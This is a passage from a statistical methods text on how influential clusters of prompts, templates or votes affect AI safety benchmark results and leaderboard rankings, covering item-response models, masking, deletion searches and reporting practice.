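Item-response models are also logistic regressions, but with an unobserved predictor. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* and Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, both use the two-parameter version:

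$$P(x_{mi}=1)=\frac{1}{1+\exp[-a_i(\theta_m-b_i)]}.$$

Here $x_{mi}$ is 1 if model m responds safely to item i. As in the Rasch model, $\theta_m$ is ability and $b_i$ is difficulty. The extra parameter, $a_i$, is discrimination, which measures how sharply the item separates safer from less safe models. Both papers estimate ability as though a model's outcomes were independent once its ability is known. Neither reports a test for dependence between items that share a template.

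The assumption directly affects the standard error. Each item adds $a_i^2P_i(1-P_i)$ to the estimated information about a model's ability. Ten near-copies of an item therefore add ten times as much estimated information as one, which makes the standard error about 3.2 times smaller if the prior is ignored. But if a model always responds to all ten in the same way, they provide only as much information as one.

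Adaptive testing can make this worse. At each step, it selects the remaining item with the most information at the model's current estimated ability. A near-copy of the last item usually has almost the same information, and the selection rule has no penalty for similarity. On a benchmark with as many near-duplicates as AdvBench, a ten-item adaptive test might contain far fewer than ten distinct requests.

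Dependence also matters when comparing very safe models. On the 1,000-item Anthropic Red Team benchmark, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* found that models with safety scores of 95.7% (43 failures) and 99.9% (one failure) could differ by nearly five units of ability. If all 43 failures came from one style of attack, that difference would mostly reflect one weakness, and deleting the cluster would remove most of the gap.

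Separation occurs here too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain that an item's discrimination has no finite estimate if the item divides the models perfectly, and that its difficulty diverges if nearly all models pass or nearly all fail. They add priors to keep the estimates stable. To test the priors, they split the models into two halves and took the 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, those items kept 28% of their estimated discrimination without the priors and 68% with them. Deleting a family of models could have a similar but smaller effect, and the estimates for some items may then come mostly from the prior.

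A family effect like the one in Nguyen and Fithian's model would not fix the dependence. It makes a group of tasks harder or easier for every AI model, and in a safety benchmark the separate item difficulties already allow for that. The trouble comes from a particular model being unusually weak against a particular template. An item-response model can represent this with an extra random effect for each pair of model and template:

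$$\log\frac{P(x_{mi}=1)}{P(x_{mi}=0)}=a_i\left(\theta_m+\gamma_{m,t(i)}-b_i\right),$$

where t(i) is the template of item i. The near-copies then share the same $\gamma$, so they no longer count as independent evidence about $\theta_m$. Estimating the extra effects requires several items per template, and an analyst would still need to delete whole templates to find out which of them a model's ability estimate depends on.

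## Clusters that hide one another's influence

Deleting one cluster at a time can miss an influential cluster if another with a similar effect stays in the data. On the invented 200-prompt benchmark, deleting template A, which has 8 failures in 80 prompts, lowers the failure rate by only 0.67 points. The drop is small because template C, with 8 failures in 10 prompts, raises the overall rate to 9%, close to A's 10%. If the analyst deletes C first, deleting A lowers the rate from 5.26% to 1.82%, a drop of 3.44 points.

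Statisticians call this masking. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2017) defines masking as failing to detect an influential point, and swamping as flagging a point that isn't influential. Template B is a case of swamping. Deleting it raises the failure rate by 1 percentage point when C is in the data, but by only 0.07 percentage points when C has been removed. B seems to lower the rate mainly because C raises it.

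A's unmasked shift of 3.44 points is still ordinary for a template of A's size. With C deleted and ρ = 0.1, deleting an 80-prompt template would typically move the rate by about 3.5 points.

### Identical rows

Masking is easiest to work out for exact copies. Suppose m rows of a regression have the same predictor values x and the same outcome, so that each has leverage h and residual e. Deleting one of them shifts the estimates by $(X^TX)^{-1}x\,e/(1-h)$. For deleting a whole set S at once, Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, give the exact formula

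$$\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{(S)}=\left(X^TX-X_S^TX_S\right)^{-1}X_S^Te_S,$$

where $X_S$ and $e_S$ hold the predictor values and residuals of the deleted rows. When the rows are identical, $X_S^TX_S=m\,xx^T$ and $X_S^Te_S=m\,x\,e$. The Sherman–Morrison identity, a standard rule for updating a matrix inverse, then gives

$$\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{(S)}=\frac{m\,(X^TX)^{-1}x\,e}{1-mh}.$$

Dividing by the shift for a single row leaves

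$$\frac{m(1-h)}{1-mh}.$$

For five copies with h = 0.15, the ratio is 5 × 0.85/0.25 = 17. Deleting all five moves the estimates 17 times as far as deleting one, whereas adding up five single deletions would give a factor of 5. For Cook's distance, the factor is 17², or 289. The ratio grows without limit as mh approaches 1, because the copies then supply nearly all the information about some coefficient.

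Leverages this high occur in small groups. Suppose a harm category has its own coefficient and contains six prompts: five copies on which the model fails and one prompt on which it is safe. The category's failure rate is 83%. Deleting one copy lowers the rate to 80%, while deleting all five lowers it to zero, a drop 25 times as large. The effect is much milder for a plain failure rate. In the 25-scenario benchmark with all five failures in one scenario, each run has leverage 1/125, and deleting all five failures lowers the rate 5.17 times as much as deleting one.

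Deleting whole clusters solves the problem if all the copies are in the same cluster. If they are spread over several clusters, as when a pooled benchmark includes both AdvBench and the StrongREJECT items taken from it, the copies left after deleting one cluster still keep the estimate from changing much.

### Masking between clusters

Templates C and D are the only role-play templates on the invented benchmark. Suppose the model had failed on eight of the ten prompts in D as well as in C. The failure rate would be 80% for role-play and 5.6% for direct requests, a difference of 74.4 points. Deleting either C or D alone would not change that difference. Deleting both would leave no role-play prompts, so the coefficient could not be estimated.

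Templates C and D would both have a Cook's distance of zero for the role-play effect. The CV3 standard error would be only 3.5 points, because only deleting a direct template changes the coefficient. The agreement between C and D is some evidence that role-play weakens the model's safeguards, but they could also agree because they have the same writer or because the judge misreads role-play. Partial leverage can still flag the problem, since it depends only on the predictors and remains 0.45 for each template. A simpler precaution is to count the clusters that contain each attack style before deleting any.

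MINCE, a paper on shortening benchmarks, includes a case of masking between models. Das and colleagues used results from seven models to choose how many items a shortened benchmark needs, then repeated the procedure with each of the 98 possible combinations of one to four models removed. For IFEval, the chosen size was 250 items with all seven models, and it stayed at 250 when any single model was removed. It changed for 11 of the 98 combinations, all of which included both Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B among the removed models.

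Sixteen combinations removed that pair. Five of them left the size at 250, and all five also removed Qwen3-8B, so a third deletion can cancel the effect of the first two. In the other eleven, the size rose to 300 if Phi-4-mini stayed in the pool and fell to 200 if it didn't.

This mattered little in practice. The procedure adds items in steps of 50 until a further step reduces the error by less than 1 percentage point, and at 250 items the reduction was 0.9 points, so a small change could raise it to the threshold. On MMLU and GSM8K the chosen size never changed. Still, an analyst who stopped after the seven single deletions would have called the IFEval result completely stable, and testing the 21 pairs was enough to show that it was not.

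### Searching for influential sets

Trying every pair is often affordable. There are 300 pairs of 25 scenarios, 3,081 pairs of METR's 79 task families, and 21,321 pairs of the 207 groups in AdvBench. For a failure rate, the analyst doesn't even need to go back to the data. If $s_g$ is the shift from deleting cluster g alone, the shift from deleting g and h together is

$$\bar y-\bar y_{(g,h)}=\frac{(N-N_g)\,s_g+(N-N_h)\,s_h}{N-N_g-N_h}.$$

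For templates A and C, the joint shift is 7.18 points, while their separate shifts add up to 4.41. A pair whose joint shift is much larger than the sum is a candidate for masking. Larger sets can also be checked if there are few clusters, since there are only 12,650 ways to choose four scenarios from 25. There are over a billion ways to choose four observations from 400, and analyzing them all at one second each would take more than 33 years.

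Greedy deletion takes less computation. The analyst deletes each cluster in turn, removes the one that moves the result furthest in the direction of interest, refits the model, and repeats with the clusters that remain. On the invented benchmark, a search for the largest fall in the failure rate removes C, then A, then B, and reaches zero. Refitting after each removal reveals A's influence. But a greedy search can miss a pair like the two matching role-play templates, because deleting either one alone doesn't move the coefficient, so it's worth also deleting every pair when there are few enough.

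Zhao and colleagues instead measure a point's influence against many random subsets of the other data and record the largest and smallest values. The largest value is good at finding masked points, because at least one subset probably leaves out the points that hide them. The smallest guards against swamping, because an ordinary point will look ordinary in some subset. Zhao and colleagues worked with single observations and far more predictors than a benchmark analysis would have, but the idea also applies to clusters.

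For models that are slow to refit, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, offer an approximation. It gives each observation a weight of 1, treats deletion as lowering the weight to 0, and assumes that the result changes in a straight line in between. To look for a set whose deletion lowers a result:

1. Fit the model once to all the data.
2. For each observation i, calculate the score $\psi_i$, the rate at which the result changes as the weight of i increases.
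3. Sort the scores and select the largest positive ones, up to the number of deletions allowed.
4. Add up the selected scores to predict how far the result would fall.
5. Delete the selected observations and refit the model.

The refit gives the true effect of deleting that set. The worst possible set of the same size must have at least as large an effect, so if the conclusion changes at step 5, that finding holds even if the prediction at step 4 was poor.

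The method selects single observations, but the scores add up, so adapting it to clusters is simple. The score for cluster g is

$$\Psi_g=\sum_{i\in g}\psi_i,$$

and the analyst sorts the clusters by this total. For a coefficient in a linear regression, $\psi_i$ is the matching entry of $(X^TX)^{-1}x_ie_i$, which is the exact deletion formula without the division by $1-h_i$. For a failure rate the cluster score is $N_g(\bar y_g-\bar y)/N$, or 3.55 points for template C and 0.40 for A. These are the two largest, so the method selects the right pair, but it predicts a fall of 3.95 points where the refit shows 7.18.

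Broderick and colleagues consider dropping a small share of the observations, often less than 1%. In a benchmark of 25 equally sized scenarios, dropping just one removes 4% of the data. A cluster search should therefore limit the number of clusters it drops and report the share of prompts they contain.

### Where the approximations fail

Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, tested several search methods on linear regressions where deleting at most 1% of the data was known to reverse the sign of a slope. A method failed if deleting the points it selected and refitting the model did not reverse the sign.

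One dataset had 1,000 points with a slope of about −1 and a single distant point at x = y = 1,000,000, which pulled the overall slope to nearly +1. The method of Broderick and colleagues selected one of the ordinary points instead of the distant one. The distant point had leverage $h_i$ close to 1, so the line passed almost through it, and its residual and therefore its score were close to zero. Dividing the score by $1-h_i$ corrects this, and a method that used exact single deletions found the point.

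Exact single deletions failed when there were ten distant points. In this dataset, 1,000 points again had a slope of about −1, but a clump of ten far to the right made the overall slope 0.52. Deleting the clump brought the slope to −0.99. When a method scored one clump point at a time, the other nine kept the fitted line from moving much, and both additive methods selected a mixture of clump points and ordinary ones. They failed in the same way when the main group had almost no spread in its predictor, so the clump supplied most of the information about the slope.

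Huang and colleagues also prove that two points can completely hide each other's influence. As a pair with nearly equal outcomes moves further out, the sum of their single-deletion effects goes to zero, while the effect of deleting both generally does not.

The additive methods failed on real data too. In a set of 65,539 measurements of gene activity in mouse cells, deleting 172 points (0.26%) reverses the association between two genes, but neither additive method found such a set when allowed to delete up to 1% of the points. Both also failed on 340 house sales, where three houses with pools determine the sign of the effect of pool size. Greedy deletion with exact refits was the only method that passed every test. It took 76 seconds on 75,000 observations with 50 predictors, compared with 0.03 seconds for the approximation and about an hour for one method based on mathematical optimisation.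 Other researchers have built datasets on which greedy deletion fails, but Huang and colleagues found no realistic example.

A safety benchmark won't reproduce the most extreme of these cases, because a pass-or-fail outcome can't be a million, but its predictors can still be very uneven. If an evaluator regresses failures on prompt length, one template with very long prompts would form a distant clump like the one above. Deleting the whole template would reveal its influence without any search. If there were two such templates, each would hide the other's influence when only one was deleted.

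### Votes on model leaderboards

Researchers have applied these searches to leaderboards based on votes. On Chatbot Arena, a user writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a ranking by giving each model a score θ, with

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ beats model } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

This is a logistic regression, so the approximation applies directly. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used it on historical votes from the GPT-4 era. Dropping two of the 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first. In both votes, one of the two leading versions of GPT-4 had lost to a much weaker model. Upsets like these have residuals close to the maximum, because the fitted regression gives the stronger model a high probability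 of winning.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) repeated the test in May 2026 on seven datasets, including two from sport. The table gives the fewest deletions that each study found would change first place.

| Dataset | Votes or games | Huang and colleagues | Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 |
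| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 |

The size of any set that works is an upper limit on the size of the smallest one, so where the columns differ, the lower number is closer to the truth. Both studies weight wins and ties in effectively the same way, so the tenfold gap for WebDev Arena probably comes from how they searched. A leaderboard may seem robust only because the search missed a smaller set.

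Narrow margins explain much of the fragility. When Huang and colleagues removed every Chatbot Arena match involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 deletions instead of two. The basketball result also supports this explanation, since careless voting can't account for it. Requiring a clear gap between confidence intervals makes a ranking harder to overturn, but still not safe. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed about 13 times as many changes on average under that rule, and on Chatbot Arena 19 deletions were enough to reverse a pair of neighbouring models lower in the ranking.

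They also deleted clusters by removing all the matches of one model. They predicted the effect by summing the scores of its matches and then correcting for the data that remained, so there is a published precedent for summing scores over clusters. Removing the most influential model from Chatbot Arena took out 6.2% of the votes and changed the ranks of 28 other models, one of them by ten places. On MT-bench, the same step removed 30.3% of the votes and changed no ranks, though with only six models, few ranks could change.

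These results don't transfer directly to a safety benchmark built from templates. Arena users mostly write their own prompts, so a single vote can plausibly be wrong on its own, and deleting two unrelated bad votes is a reasonable test. In a templated benchmark, a faulty scoring rule affects every prompt made from the same template. If prompts are picked from many templates because the model failed on them, those failures have no common cause, so deleting the prompts doesn't test the effect of any particular fault. Arena votes aren't fully independent either, because one person may cast many of them, and both studies acknowledge some dependence of this kind.

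The outcome also differs, because an arbitrarily small shift can change a leaderboard's leader if the top two scores are close enough, whereas dropping 1% of a benchmark's prompts can lower a failure rate by at most about 1 percentage point.

MT-bench is closer to a templated benchmark. Its developers wrote its 80 questions, which received 3,355 human votes, or about 42 per question. Removing 92 votes, roughly the number cast on two questions, changes its leader. Neither study deleted whole questions, so MT-bench appears robust to the removal of scattered votes but may not be robust to a flawed question.

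### What a worst case should be compared with

A search for the most damaging set always returns one, even when every cluster is ordinary. If a model fails on fewer than 1% of independent prompts, deleting the right 1% removes every failure. Broderick and colleagues acknowledge that a result can be sensitive to such deletions even when the statistical model is correct and the dataset is large.

More data doesn't help, because the search compares an effect with the spread of the data, while a significance test compares it with a standard error that shrinks as N grows. If outcomes are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, deleting the highest 1% lowers their mean by about 0.027σ, whatever the sample size. The standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt N$, so the same deletion amounts to 2.7 standard errors with 10,000 observations and 27 with a million.

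The search picks the most extreme set, so random deletions aren't the right comparison, because they show the effect of a typical set. For example, Huang and colleagues found that dropping a random 1% of Chatbot Arena votes left the leader in place in 77 of 100 trials. Among 25 ordinary clusters of equal size with normally distributed failure rates, the two highest rates will together be about 2.5 standard deviations above what a pair chosen in advance would average.

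The right reference value is the largest influence that the same search would find if nothing were wrong. Konrad and Kuschnig derive its approximate distribution for linear regression. If the size of the set stays fixed as the data grow, and the predictors or residuals have heavy tails, the maximum follows a Fréchet distribution, under which very large values are fairly common. With light tails, or sets that grow slowly with the data, it follows a Gumbel distribution, under which such values are rarer. To apply the test, an analyst sets aside the suspect set, divides the other observations into blocks, finds the largest influence in each block, and fits the distribution to those maxima. Once adjusted for the smaller size of the blocks, the fitted distribution gives a p-value for the observed maximum.

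Most safety benchmarks have too few clusters for this, since 25 scenarios would make only five blocks of five. Simulation is more practical. The analyst simulates results as for the scaled distance of a single cluster, but runs the whole search on each simulated benchmark, including pairs and triples if the original search covered them. The largest joint shifts from the simulations show how fragile an ordinary benchmark of this shape would look.

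When failures are rare, we can get the reference value by counting. Suppose a search of the 25-scenario benchmark, with five runs per scenario, finds two scenarios whose deletion brings the failure rate to zero. The table shows how often such a pair would exist if failures were distributed randomly across runs.

| Failures in 125 runs | Failure rate | Chance that some pair of scenarios contains them all |
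|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 100% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 0.03% |

With two failures, the search was certain to find such a pair, so finding one tells us nothing. With five failures, independent runs would produce such a pair in about one of every 3,100 benchmarks, and any correlation within scenarios would make such pairs more common.

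## Acting on a flagged cluster and reporting the result

Evaluators usually have to defend a conclusion, for example that a failure rate is under a limit, that one model is safer than another, or that role-play makes failures more likely. Cook's distance alone can't show whether deleting a cluster changes that conclusion.

Suppose models X and Y each answer 20 prompts from each of ten templates, and Y fails on one more prompt than X overall, so X appears safer by 0.5 percentage points. The table gives X's lead after each deletion, with Cook's distances on the cluster-jackknife (CV3) scale.

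| Template deleted | Y's failures minus X's in that template | X's lead after deletion (points) | Cook's distance | Safer model after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | +5.0 | 0.95 | X |
| 2 or 3 | +2 | −0.6 | 0.05 | Y |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 | +1 | 0 | 0.01 | Tie |
| 9 or 10 | 0 | +0.6 | under 0.001 | X |

Template 1 has almost the largest distance possible, but deleting it only widens X's lead. Deleting template 2, with a distance of 0.05, puts Y ahead.

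Write $\hat\theta$ for the estimate and c for the value that separates the two conclusions, which is zero for a difference and the limit for a failure rate. A deletion can change the conclusion only if it moves the estimate towards c by at least the gap between them. Dividing the shift and the gap by the standard error and squaring gives

$$D_g\ge\left(\frac{\hat\theta-c}{SE}\right)^2.$$

The right-hand side is the squared test statistic, which is 0.012 for X and Y. Templates 4 to 8 have exactly that distance, so deleting any one of them produces a tie. A fixed cut-off such as 1 or 4/G does not depend on the gap, so it is safer to recompute the conclusion after every deletion and record whether it changed.

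*AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, includes a real example. Its main ranking covers 12 models and 527 clear-cut cases, of which 180 are patients' posts from Reddit. Without those posts, GPT-5-mini falls from third place to eighth, although the published accuracies imply that its score drops only from 78.0% to about 77.8%. Five other models overtake it because they did worse on the Reddit posts than on the remaining cases. An influence analysis of GPT-5-mini's accuracy alone would not have flagged the Reddit posts.

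Claude Opus 4.7 stayed first and Llama 3.3 70B stayed last whichever source the researchers removed. Other studies also find that the middle of a ranking is less stable than the ends. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* resampled its prompts 1,000 times and compared the rankings from its twelve judge wordings. In 83.6% of the resamples, whether GLM or Claude Sonnet ranked as safer depended on the wording, but the safest and least safe models kept their places at least 99% of the time. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found the same pattern among 13 models.

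A distance pooled over many coefficients can also be larger for the wrong cluster. Suppose a regression has 12 coefficients with uncorrelated estimates, one for role-play and the rest for the intercept, languages and subjects. One cluster moves only the French coefficient, by three standard errors, so its pooled distance is 9/12, or 0.75. Another moves only the role-play coefficient, by 1.5 standard errors, so its distance is 0.19. If the question is about role-play, only the second cluster matters. Cook's version of the distance for chosen coefficients avoids this problem.

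### Checks on a leaderboard and on agent benchmarks

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) provides a good model for a conclusion-based check. Kotawala calls the gap between two models resolved if the benchmark has enough questions to detect a gap of that size 80% of the time, using a test at the 5% level. This is equivalent to requiring an observed gap of at least 2.8 standard errors, so a gap can be statistically significant and still unresolved.

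Kotawala applied the rule to the ten highest-scoring models on an older leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Treating the questions as independent left four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models unresolved. Multiplying the required number of questions by the design effect for subjects raised the number of unresolved gaps to six.

One of the two changed verdicts concerns the models in fourth and fifth place, which are 6.6 points apart. The paired differences have a within-subject correlation of only 0.036, but the average subject has 859 questions, so the design effect is 31.5. This raises the required number of questions from 432 to 13,621, slightly more than the benchmark has.

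Kotawala then dropped each subject in turn and repeated the whole calculation. Six gaps remained unresolved after 11 of the deletions, and five after dropping only health, law or psychology, so no single subject is responsible for the increase from four. Changing the definition of a cluster had a larger effect. Splitting each subject in half left five gaps unresolved, and grouping questions into four difficulty levels left nine. The difficulty groups are a doubtful choice, though, because Kotawala formed them from the same models' scores.

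*Agent Evaluation Reliability* reports a more sensitive result. It estimates how reliably nine agent benchmarks rank the underlying models rather than their scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools). Removing CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce results from scientific papers, lowered the estimated reliability more than any other deletion, and the signal-to-noise ratio fell below the paper's reference range of 2 to 3. A finer deletion showed that most of this effect came from the runs with a single scaffold, CORE Agent.

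CORE-Bench Hard is influential because it has the most runs and the widest range of scores, and it separates the models best. Discarding it as an outlier would remove the most informative evidence in the collection.

The same paper also illustrates the problem with pooled distances. When the researchers removed one combination of benchmark and scaffold at a time, the variance component for interactions between tasks and models changed most relative to its size, but it never exceeded 0.6% of the total variance. The next largest relative changes were in components that shift every model's score together, which can't affect a ranking under shared conditions.

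### Stability under single deletions

A conclusion that survives every single deletion may still have little support. Since no distance for a single estimate can exceed G/(G − 1) on the CV3 scale, the condition above implies that no single deletion can change the conclusion if

$$\frac{|\hat\theta-c|}{SE_{CV3}}>\sqrt{\frac{G}{G-1}}.$$

With ten clusters, the right-hand side is 1.05, so a difference of 1.1 standard errors between two models passes the check for every deletion even though its p-value is about 0.30. If a CV3 confidence interval already excludes c, passing the check adds no support. The check is more useful when a published interval treats prompts as independent, because a result can then look significant even if it depends on one template.

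Deleting one cluster at a time also doesn't remove a fault that several clusters share, such as one introduced by a common author or judge, and it can miss clusters that mask each other's influence.

A failed check is more informative. In *One Table, Many Queries*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared methods for generating, completing and predicting tabular data. They correlated the methods' rankings on different tasks, then recomputed each correlation with every method left out in turn. Of 133 correlations, 44 changed sign or fell to zero after at least one deletion. The published figure marks these with a dagger, so readers can see which signs depend on a single method.

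The range of leave-cluster-out estimates is not a confidence interval, because any two of the estimates share nearly all their data and so differ much less than estimates from fresh sets of clusters would. With 25 ordinary clusters of equal size, a typical deletion moves the estimate by a fifth of a standard error, and the full range is about 0.8 standard errors wide, roughly a fifth of the width of a 95% interval. With 100 clusters, the range is about an eighth of the interval's width.

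*Agent Evaluation Reliability* reports both leave-one-out ranges and bootstrap intervals for its test of whether adjusted model estimates agreed better than plain average scores with four outside benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, the adjusted estimates had an advantage of 0.22 in rank correlation across 20 models. Leaving out one model at a time gave values from 0.13 to 0.26, but the bootstrap interval ran from −0.05 to 0.50. No deletion reversed the sign of the difference on any of the four benchmarks, but every bootstrap interval included zero. The paper calls the leave-one-out ranges influence diagnostics, not confidence intervals.

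### From a flag to a diagnosis

After flagging a cluster, an analyst should read its transcripts, including the responses that passed. Huang and colleagues did this for the two votes that decided first place on Chatbot Arena. They report that GPT-5.1 judged the voter's preference atypical in both cases. But the search had selected those votes because they were upsets, so they were likely to look odd. The test is fairer if flagged and unflagged transcripts are mixed and the reader isn't told which are which.

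The next step is to check whether the judge errs more often on the flagged template than on the others. Only that kind of scoring fault could make the template stand out, because errors at a uniform rate shrink the gaps between templates. If the judge mislabels a share ε of responses in both directions, a true failure rate π appears as ε + (1 − 2ε)π, and every gap shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε. On the invented 200-prompt benchmark, the gap between template C and the other templates is 74.7 points. If the judge had a 5% error rate on every template, the true gap would be 83 points. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* uses similar algebra for swapped labels and warns that errors related to the score could enlarge an effect.

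A single human reader is also an imperfect standard. In *AcuityBench*, two of the researchers independently rated the urgency conveyed by 132 model responses on a four-level scale. They agreed with each other on 73% of the responses and with the AI judge on 75% and 84%. One disagreement with the judge is therefore weak evidence of a fault, but eight out of eight on a single template would be strong evidence.

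The analyst should then look for near-duplicates in the cluster and in the rest of the benchmark. If the failures still seem genuine, the analyst can use new prompts from the same template to test whether the weakness is real. The test is needed because the analyst picked the cluster for its extreme result, so its observed failure rate probably overstates the true one. The new prompts should vary the request as well as the wording, otherwise they only add near-duplicates.

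The diagnosis determines the response. For template C, which has eight failures in ten prompts, the options would be:

| Diagnosis | Evidence | Response | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring error | Blind readers judge all eight responses safe | Correct the scores | 5.0% |
| Over-represented template | The ten prompts repeat one request | Average them and count them as one prompt | 5.7% |
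| Real weakness | The failures are genuine and new prompts also fail | Keep the template and report it separately | 9.0% |

### Deletion, reweighting and separate reporting

Deleting a template makes sense when its scores are meaningless and can't be corrected, because keeping it would distort every model's failure rate. If the scores can be corrected, that is better than deletion, which discards whatever could be learned from the prompts.

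The main objection to deletion is that it encourages selective scrutiny. A developer has more reason to look for faults in templates that its model fails than in those it passes. If reviewers inspect only the failures, every correction lowers the reported failure rate, while harmful responses that the judge wrongly passed go undetected. Reviewers can reduce this bias by also auditing some unflagged templates, applying each exclusion to every model, and publishing the original result next to the corrected one.

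Deletion is also an extreme form of reweighting. Let w be the share of the total weight that template C receives, with the other templates keeping their relative weights. The failure rate is then

$$5.3\%+74.7w\ \text{percentage points}.$$

Deleting C sets w to zero, and the benchmark as written sets it to 5%. The failure rate exceeds 10% when w is above about 6.3%. If the benchmark's builder had written 13 prompts from C instead of ten, and the model had still failed on 80% of them, it would have exceeded a 10% limit. The verdict therefore depends on how many prompts the builder happened to write, which is a poor basis for it.

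One alternative is to use weights from real usage. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) recommend multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hate and toxicity requests. These categories made up about 0.05% and 0.14% of queries in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. That gives an estimated one unrefused request per 100,000 queries for self-harm and about seven for hate and toxicity, a wider gap than the refusal rates suggest.

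Usage weights suit claims about ordinary users but can badly understate deliberate misuse. An attacker who finds that C's role-play works can use it every time, which is equivalent to setting w to 1. Weighting by frequency also leaves out severity, so a rare request for help with a weapon would get almost no weight. Yu and colleagues argue for including severity, but only 36 of the benchmarks they reviewed distinguish levels of harm.

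*AcuityBench* tried reweighting as well as deletion. Giving its four urgency levels equal weight lowered every model's accuracy and moved some models by up to three places in the ranking. The paper notes that the pooled score describes the released cases, not the patients a deployed system would see. Equal weighting describes a third population, so an evaluator should name the intended population before choosing weights.

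Reporting the flagged cluster separately keeps all the information. The evaluator would report a 9.0% failure rate overall, with 80% on template C and 5.3% on the rest. But a decision may need one number, and a developer may quote only the lowest. Small clusters also give imprecise rates. Even if C's ten prompts were independent, the 95% interval for its failure rate would run from 44% to 97%.

In safety work, an odd cluster may be the finding, which is a strong reason to keep it. Kaur compares the evidence from a single harmful response with that from a test that produces none. Suppose an evaluator runs 520 independent prompts to decide whether the true failure rate is 0.01% or 0.005%. By Kaur's formula, one failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a clean result lowers them by less than 3%. Deleting the only failing cluster would discard the stronger evidence and leave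 a clean result that barely changes the odds.

Kaur also finds that clean results become the stronger evidence when failures are common. For example, a clean result on 520 prompts does more to distinguish a 0.5% failure rate from a 1% rate than a single failure does. But a reproducible failure still proves that the model can produce the harmful output, however many other prompts get safe responses.

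When a flagged cluster reflects a genuine failure, the best default is to report its result separately. The evaluator can add reweighting if they have a defensible target population. Deletion is best kept for faults that a blind check has confirmed.

### A reporting table

Evaluators have no standard format for reporting cluster influence. Kotawala's checklist for comparing two models is a useful starting point, which includes publishing the outcome of every item so that others can repeat the analysis. The table below extends the checklist to clusters, using the 200-prompt benchmark and a claim that the failure rate is under 10%. The last three rows are based on an invented follow-up.

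| What to report | Entry for the 200-prompt benchmark |
|---|---|
| Conclusion at stake | The failure rate is under 10% |
| Result and weighting | 9.0% (18 of 200), with equal weight per prompt; 9.5% with equal weight per template |
| Main clusters, chosen in advance | Ten templates of 10 to 80 prompts |
| Uncertainty | CV3 standard error of 3.9 points; 95% interval from 0.2% to 17.8% |
| Effective number of clusters | 4.5 if prompts within a template are uncorrelated, 1.8 if perfectly correlated |
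| Lowest and highest rates after deleting one template | 5.3% without C; 10.0% without B |
| Largest Cook's distance and its scale | C, 0.91, using the CV3 variance |
| How unusual C is for its size | Chance of a ten-prompt template with eight or more failures: about 0.5% at ρ = 0.1, 15% at ρ = 0.37 |
| Finer level | Deleting one prompt moves the rate by at most 0.46 points |
| Coarser level | 5.6% without the role-play templates; 40% without the direct ones |
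| Lowest and highest rates after deleting two templates | 1.8% without A and C; 10.7% without B and any one of D to J |
| Effect on the conclusion | The full interval includes rates well above 10%, so the claim is not established; deleting B alone brings the rate to the limit |
| Transcript and scoring check | Blind readers confirmed all eight failures in C and found no near-duplicates |
| Follow-up test | The model failed on 34 of 50 new prompts from C's template |
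| Action taken | No deletions; C reported separately as a confirmed weakness, with 5.3% for the other templates |
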